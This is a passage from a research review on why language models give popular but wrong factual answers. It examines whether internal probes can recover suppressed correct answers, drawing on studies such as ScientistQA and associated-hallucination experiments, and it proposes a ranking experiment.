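The first ratio compares how common the two keys are in the training text, and the second compares how closely the question is tied to each. Suppose the wrong key is ten times as common, but the question is four times as typical of the right one. If nothing else matters, the odds of a right answer are 4 to 10, so the model gives it about 29% of the time. If the wrong key were only twice as common, the odds would be 2 to 1. The model can therefore get a fact right or wrong depending on how common the wrong key is, even if the fact's own frequency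 stays the same.

The formula makes the strong assumptions that only two keys compete, that each almost always leads to its answer, that the rest of the prompt favours neither, and that the associations in the model match frequencies in the training text. It therefore assumes that the model has the knowledge it needs, and can't be used to show that it does.

To check that assumption, Tong and colleagues limited their main analysis to 1,084 ScientistQA questions that they call "probe-known". The probes are separate factual questions that the model answers from memory, not classifiers on hidden states. Llama 3.1 8B answered the probes correctly but still chose the wrong scientist in 461 of the 1,084 questions (43%). Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so the facts it recalled did little to improve its comparisons.

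### Removing one clue at a time

Tong and colleagues then tested whether particular keywords caused the errors. A network represents each input token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and they replaced a keyword's embedding with the average over the whole vocabulary, which removes its meaning but keeps its place in the sentence. For a final test they chose 91 wrongly answered questions in which one keyword favoured the right scientist and another the wrong one. They sampled ten answers per question under each condition:

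| Keyword removed | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| The one favouring the wrong answer | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| The one favouring the right answer | 15.4% | 83.5% |
| Both | 25.9% | 70.5% |

As a control, the researchers removed words of the same length elsewhere in the question, which left 38.0% of sampled answers correct. The 14.5-point gain therefore comes from removing that particular keyword. This is good evidence that a misleading association can suppress an answer the model is able to give. The effect is limited, however, since almost half of the sampled answers were still wrong after the researchers removed the strongest misleading clue they could find.

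Strong associations alone don't cause errors. Across the larger set of questions, removing a keyword shifted the model's preference by about as much when its answer was right as when it was wrong. But two keywords pulled strongly in opposite directions more often when the answer was wrong (19.3% of keyword pairs) than when it was right (13.7%). The 5.5-point difference is statistically significant but small, and most pairs in wrongly answered questions show no such conflict.

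### Exposure to one association shifts the choice

The keywords in ScientistQA are linked to real people, and nobody knows exactly how often the training text mentions a person and a keyword together. Tong and colleagues therefore invented 50 pairs of people and trained three existing 3-billion-parameter models on 40 sentences about each person. They varied how often these sentences linked the person to one of two fictional institutions.

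At the highest dose, 28 of the 40 sentences about one person mentioned institution B and 2 mentioned institution F. For the other person, the numbers were reversed. At dose zero, each institution appeared in 2 sentences about each person. The remaining sentences stated unrelated facts, so both people remained equally familiar at every dose.

In the test, the prompt contained short biographies of both people, and a question about other facts determined which of them was right. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, which therefore gave no information about the answer. The researchers measured how much more the model favoured the wrong person when that institution was the one trained more often with the wrong person. The values are differences in average log-probability per token:

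| Model | Dose 0 | Dose 0.5 | Dose 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

The slope was positive in all nine runs, three for each model, so more exposure to an association makes a model favour the associated person, even when the association is irrelevant to the question. The size of the effect varies tenfold between models. At the highest dose, switching the institution multiplies the wrong name's relative probability per token by 1.76 in Ministral but only 1.07 in Llama. A shift as small as Llama's would change an answer only when the two names were almost equally probable.

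This experiment is the strongest causal evidence for the hypothesis because it keeps familiarity constant and changes only the association. But the biographies in the prompt contained the facts needed to answer, so the experiment shows that a learned association can make a model less likely to answer from information in its prompt. That may work differently from a wrong association crowding out a fact the model has to recall.

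Competition of this kind may also be less common in ordinary questions. Tong and colleagues sorted errors by their apparent cause, using separate tests of what the model could answer. They attributed 57% of errors on the probe-known ScientistQA questions to a distracting context, but 11% of those on TriviaQA. Most TriviaQA errors came from wrong knowledge (48%) or missing knowledge (37%). The percentages are only roughly comparable because the tests differed between datasets. Some of the "wrong knowledge" may also be popular associations that the model has learned as facts.

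### Do frequent answers come first inside the network?

A popular but wrong answer might rank first in the early layers, with the right answer overtaking it only when later layers process the question fully. An error would then be a first guess that the model never corrected. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tracked predictions through the layers of four open models using the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer.

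Gupta and colleagues found a pattern of this kind for ordinary text. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked next tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early guesses. The result depends on the method used to read the layers. The plain logit lens mostly shows rare tokens in the early layers, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its known unreliability there. They also trained a tuned lens that almost ignored the word "the" during training, and "the" was still one of the most common early guesses.

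However, these frequent tokens are mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "of". A change in a model's prediction from "the" to "Canberra" does not involve a competing city. The result shows that general frequency shapes predictions before a model has made much use of the context, but it is not direct evidence that models initially favor famous people or places.

Their experiment on factual questions comes closer to testing this. When Pythia 6.9B answered correctly, one-token answers first reached the top rank around layer 15, and the first token of longer answers around layer 25. When the models answered incorrectly, long answers didn't take more layers than short ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer takes less effort to recall, which would make sense if errors followed popular associations. But they didn't measure how popular the wrong answers were, or track the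 correct answer through the layers when the models got the question wrong.

Ruscio and Thompson tested the influence of token frequency by removing a direction in the final hidden state that gives common tokens a higher score. The model's answer often changed, but rarely to the correct one. A general preference for common tokens therefore explains few of these errors. A wrong answer could still outscore the correct one because of its specific link to the subject, which removing this direction would leave in place.

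They also found facts that a model recalled correctly with one prompt layout but got wrong with another. Changing the layout doesn't change how popular the right answer and its rivals are, so popularity alone can't explain the failure. The layout must affect how much support each answer receives.

### Does the right answer still score well internally?

When a model generates a popular but wrong answer, there are three possibilities for the correct one. The model may never have stored it, in which case no score will rank it first. The model may have stored it in a way that P(True) can detect, in which case the knowledge is missing from the generated answer but isn't hidden. Or only a probe may rank it above the wrong answer. The crowding-out hypothesis explains hidden knowledge only if this third case is common, and the Volvo B58 is a single example of it.

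Output rankings suggest that when a model gets a well-known fact wrong, the right answer often still ranks high. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines errors that Mistral-7B, Qwen-8B and their base versions made with near certainty. For TriviaQA, whose questions are mostly about common facts, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 5 or 6 in the model's output. For PopQA, the median was between 16 and 42, and more than a third of the right tokens were outside the top 100. This pattern would be expected if strongly associated wrong answers outrank learned right answers on common facts, while many rare facts are missing from the model. It also fits the finding in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that errors driven by strong associations occur mainly on popular subjects. However, a rank of 5 out of tens of thousands of tokens may mean only that the model gives high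 scores to answers of the right kind, and these ranks are external scores.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines a model's internal state when it gives a competing answer instead of the right one. The prompt contains several competing values, and the model has to report one of them. When it reported the wrong one, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right value with 73.9% accuracy, 37 times the rate expected from guessing. A model can therefore represent the right answer internally while outputting a competing one. But the right value was in the prompt, so the model didn't have to recall it from training.

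None of the studies that measured or controlled the strength of a rival checked whether a probe would still rank the right answer above it. Ni and colleagues compared only outputs, and Zhang and colleagues worked with output probabilities. Tong and colleagues used hidden states to predict whether an answer was wrong, but not to rank the two candidates. Their exposure experiment could be adapted to test this by training the models on the deciding facts too, instead of putting those facts in the prompt. Researchers could then increase exposure to the rival step by step and measure K for a probe and for P(True) at each level. The hypothesis predicts that K would fall faster for P(True) than for the probe.

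## Can internal scores find the right answer when a wrong association is strong?

A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because so much text mentions Obama and Chicago together. The same association helps it complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with an answer that graders accept as correct. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue that hidden states look much alike in both cases because they mainly reflect whether a model is using learned associations, not whether its answer is true. If so, probes should be least useful for the errors the crowding-out hypothesis is about.

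### Which errors depend on the subject?

Cheang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 unfinished sentences about people, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The sentences covered four relations: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. The researchers took each model's greedy answer, graded it, and sorted the wrong answers with a test that blocks attention:

1. They recorded the model's probabilities for the next token, *P*.
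2. They ran the same prompt again but stopped later tokens from reading the person's name, which gave a second set of probabilities, *Q*.
3. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when blocking the name changes nothing:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

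4. They used the average divergence for correct answers as a threshold. A wrong answer above it is an associated hallucination, and any other wrong answer is an unassociated one.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations make up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's. An error counts only if it depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, a strict threshold that many correct answers would not meet.

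The label could also include errors that don't fit the crowding-out hypothesis. It shows that the name influenced the output, but a Hungarian-looking name could do that just by making Hungarian first names more likely. A birth date that is one year off could also count as associated, even though no popular rival is involved. The test doesn't check whether the model ever learned the right answer, so an associated hallucination is only a possible case of crowding out.

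### Associated errors are commonest on popular subjects

Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. For Llama, the lowest and highest groups look very different:

| Popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% (1/95) |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% (14/48) |

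The overall error rate halves between the two groups, while associated errors become 14 times as common. This partly follows from the definition, since a model has to learn something about a person before its answers can depend heavily on the name. Wrong associations are therefore mostly a problem with famous people, but even among the most popular, unassociated errors outnumber associated ones by more than two to one.

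### Detectors work poorly on these errors

The researchers then tested whether a detector could separate correct answers from each type of error. They trained probes on three kinds of internal data, using 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one type, and tested them on 200 of each. They also tried two measures that need no hidden states. The table shows the AUROC for Llama:

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
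|---|---|---|
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the best probe classified about 64% of cases correctly when the errors were associated and 90% when they were unassociated. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed showed a similar gap, with an AUROC of 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

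The hidden states may explain this. When a model has little information about a person, the hidden state at the end of the prompt mostly reflects the sentence template, so these states resemble one another. At layer 25, their average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) was about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated errors, whose states both contain a lot of information specific to the person. A probe can easily recognise the states with little information, but those for correct answers and associated errors overlap.

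The same overlap limits training a model to decline questions. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions on which it would make an unassociated error, and it then refused 82% of new questions of that type. But it refused questions that led to associated errors about as often (28%) as questions it had originally answered correctly (29.5%). Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those questions only to 33%.

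If associated errors are a fair sign of crowding out, it is most common on popular subjects, and these detectors are weakest on the errors it causes. That matters because people probably ask more about famous subjects than obscure ones. But the effect on overall detection may be moderate. If the AUROCs in the table hold at every level of popularity, the best probes would average 0.86 on the most popular people (0.29 × 0.69 + 0.71 × 0.93), compared with 0.93 on the least popular. In real use, nobody would know in advance which type of error to look for, and probes that Cheang and colleagues trained on a mixture reached only about 0.8.

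### A larger lead over a failed baseline

A result in the same table seems to favour the crowding-out hypothesis. The best probe beats answer probability by 0.20 on associated errors but by only 0.07 on unassociated ones. For Mistral, the leads are 0.17 and 0.03. Internal information therefore adds more where the wrong association is strong, even though overall detection is worse there.

Much of this is probably due to how the researchers chose the errors. Blocking a name changes the output most when the model had concentrated its probability on a few answers, so the test tends to select confident errors. Answer probability is bound to do badly on those, as semantic entropy did on Tan and colleagues' repeated errors. P(True) would be a fairer baseline, but Cheang and colleagues didn't test any method that asks the model to judge its own answer.

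### Detecting an error is different from ranking two answers

These detectors only compared answers to different questions, such as a wrong birth date for one person and the correct father for another. To find the right answer for Obama's birthplace, a score only has to rank "Honolulu" above "Chicago", regardless of how either compares with answers about other people.

A simple model shows how far apart the two tasks can be. Suppose a probe's score for an answer *a* to a question *q* is

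$$S(q,a) = u_q + \delta\, c(q,a) + \varepsilon_{q,a}$$

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, δ is the bonus for being right, *u* reflects how strongly the model recalls anything about the subject, and ε is random noise. If *u* and ε are normally distributed, then

$$\text{pooled AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)}}\right), \qquad \text{within-question success} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}\right)$$

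The term *u* drops out of the second formula because it is the same for every answer to a question. With a pooled AUROC of 0.69, the probe would rank a right answer above a wrong one 69% of the time if *u* never varied, 76% if *u* caused half of the variance, and 94% if it caused nine tenths. Cheang and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with both poor and excellent ranking.

In practice, though, scores often separate right from wrong answers less well within a question than across questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found this pattern on average for every model, using scores based on token probabilities in reasoning tasks. Across questions, such scores can benefit from differences in difficulty. That benefit should be smaller when the model recalls the subject strongly whether it is right or wrong, so the result may not apply to associated errors.

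Training a probe on questions the model can answer is a second reason for optimism, but it may help less here than it seems. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe this way so that it would learn to judge answers instead of recognising unfamiliar questions. The probes that scored 0.58 to 0.69 were trained specifically on associated errors, whose subjects are mostly familiar to the model. They could therefore rely much less on recognising unfamiliar questions, and they still did poorly.

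The choice of hidden state could matter more. Cheang and colleagues' best probe used the last layer at the end of the prompt, before the model had produced any answer. The probe in *Inside-Out* uses a hidden state that the model computes after receiving a proposed answer, taken from the layer that worked best on separate questions. In the Volvo B58 example, this kind of probe ranked both right answers above "BMW" despite the strong association between BMW and "B58".

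Even the 0.69 may overstate what the hidden states reveal about individual answers. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) warns that a detector can succeed by recognising the subject area or the type of question. If Llama names fathers correctly more often than it gives birth dates, a probe could score above chance just by identifying which of the two a question asks for.

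### When the model knows the deciding facts

Tong and colleagues tested detectors on errors where competing associations are likelier and the model had shown that it knew the relevant facts. These were the "probe-known" ScientistQA questions, which ask the model to choose between two scientists. The AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B are:

| Method | ScientistQA, facts known | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Three hidden-state detectors | 0.57–0.73 | 0.73–0.87 |
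| Three measures of uncertainty | 0.52–0.59 | 0.71–0.75 |
| Removing keywords | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The hidden-state detectors did about as badly as Cheang and colleagues' probes on associated errors. The two studies defined errors differently, so it is less likely that the attention-blocking test alone produced the poor results.

The keyword method did much better. It removes the word in the question that most affects the model's preference between the two candidates, then checks how much each remaining word matters. Removing a misleading word behind a wrong answer often makes the remaining words favor the other candidate, while removing the main support for a right answer tends to leave neither candidate clearly favored. A classifier trained on these changes predicts whether the original answer was correct.

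This is a reason for caution about claims of hidden knowledge. The method compares two answers to one question, as K does, by measuring their output probabilities under altered versions of the prompt. Tong and colleagues altered the prompt inside the network, but deleting words from the text might work nearly as well. If so, much of what a probe might find in such cases could also be found without access to the model's internals. The method needs a rival answer for comparison, which ScientistQA supplies.

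Frontier models also make errors of this kind. Hu and colleagues asked each model separately about the two facts that decide a ScientistQA question. One configuration of Claude answered both correctly for 76% of the questions but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These wrong choices made up 61% of its errors. This evidence is behavioural, so it can't show what a probe would find.

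### Common misconceptions

An influential early claim about hidden knowledge came from tests on common misconceptions. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tested LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite answers based on false beliefs. About 32% of the model's generated answers were true, whereas a probe on one attention head separated true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy. The paper reported a 40% gap between probe and generation, but the two tasks aren't comparable, because random guessing gets half of true-or-false judgements right. Shifting the activity of selected heads towards the average for true answers raised the share of true replies to 49%, so these heads do affect what the model generates. However, the probe may have relied partly on wording. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined a newer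 version of TruthfulQA with one true and one false answer per question. Six features of the wording, including negation, hedging and length, separated the two with 68.9% accuracy without the question. The paper also cites a fine-tuned language model that reached 83% from the answers alone, although that model could use its own knowledge as well as the answers' style. A probe trained on such answers may therefore learn partly how true answers are worded, so the original comparison is weak evidence that the model knew the truth.

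### Why probes and outputs disagree

A probe can be more accurate than a model's output without revealing facts that a wrong association has suppressed. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, distinguished three kinds of disagreement:

- confabulation, where the output is confidently wrong and the probe is uncertain;
- "deception", where the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right;
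- heterogeneity, where the probe and the output do better on different questions.

They use the word "deception" to match earlier work and don't claim that the model intends to mislead. Crowding out should produce this kind of disagreement, with a strong rival in the output and the right answer still clear inside. They looked for it in two small and now very old models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using questions with two possible answers. The accuracies for GPT-J, in percent, were:

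| | BoolQ (yes–no questions) | SciQ (science exams) | CREAK (true or false claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

The probe and the output rarely contradicted each other with confidence on BoolQ and SciQ. When only one was right, it was the output nearly as often as the probe. The probe's advantage came largely from better calibration, meaning its confidence matched its success rate more closely. On SciQ, the probe scored 4.5 points higher than the output, and averaging the two added another 1.9 points, so the output contained some information the probe had missed.

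Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there. The output's accuracy on CREAK was no better than guessing, possibly because the threshold between "true" and "false" was in the wrong place, as Villuri and colleagues found in their logic task. Liu and colleagues didn't test a correction for this, but they thought better prompts would probably change the results, especially on CREAK.

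The researchers also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers. The fine-tuned model's output beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, although the probe was 1.7 points better on BoolQ. Some of a probe's usual advantage may therefore come from its labelled training examples. None of these results show how a probe behaves when a wrong association is strong, because the researchers didn't sort questions by that strength.

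### How to test the ranking directly

Nobody seems to have measured how well a probe ranks the answers to questions on which a model makes associated errors. Most of the materials already exist. Cheang and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues both used versions of Llama-3-8B, included questions about spouses, and had Qwen2.5-14B grade answers. An experiment could combine their methods:

1. Collect a model's wrong greedy answers and sort them with the attention-blocking test. Each wrong answer becomes the rival for its question.
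2. Keep the facts that the model can complete when given the text that preceded them in their source, as in WikiProfile.
3. Score the right answer and the rival with a probe trained on other people, with P(True) and with the answer probability.
4. Compare how often each score ranks the right answer above the rival, separately for associated and unassociated errors and among people of similar popularity.

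The second step matters because a probe can't find an answer that the model never stored. A simpler filter would ask each question several times and keep those the model sometimes answers correctly. *HACK* (2025) sorts questions this way, with six attempts each. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B was right every time on 66.0% of questions and never right on 30.6%, leaving only 3.4% in between. The filter would discard most of the errors the experiment is meant to study, including any where the model has stored the right answer but almost never generates it.

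The fourth step uses a single pair of answers because K can hide the effect of one strong rival. Suppose a question has one right answer and 220 wrong ones, roughly the number that the models in *Inside-Out* produced for spouses. If a score ranks the right answer above every wrong one except the rival, K is 219/220, or 0.995. K is almost perfect even though the score ranks the model's actual wrong answer first. K* would be 0 here, but it would also be 0 if any of the other 219 wrong answers ranked above the right one.

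Rivals may also differ from right answers in ways unrelated to the question. If they are usually more famous, a probe could succeed by giving famous names lower scores. Villuri and colleagues checked for such clues by training a second probe on the proposed conclusions without the premises. It reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the probe given both, so the conclusions alone contained strong clues. In another task, they made every false answer the true answer to a different question, and a probe given only the answers did no better than chance. The same method could work for spouses if every rival were the right answer to another question in the set. Length and format can also be clues, so they need checking too. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe chose a correct answer for 34 of 39 questions, but a selector that used only such surface features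 did so for 35.

If crowding out explains hidden knowledge, the probe should rank the right answer above the rival much more often than P(True) does, and this difference should be larger for associated errors than for unassociated ones. If hidden states mainly reflect what the model is recalling, as Cheang and colleagues argue, the probe should often rank the rival above the right answer. If both the probe and P(True) rank the right answer first, the knowledge isn't hidden.

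The experiment would need more questions than *Inside-Out* used for any one relation. Its test set for Llama has 445 questions about spouses. If 11% of them led to associated errors, as in Cheang and colleagues' data, there would be about 50 cases, and a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of 14 percentage points. With all 1,406 of Llama's associated errors, the margin would be under 3 points, though removing facts the model never stored would increase it.
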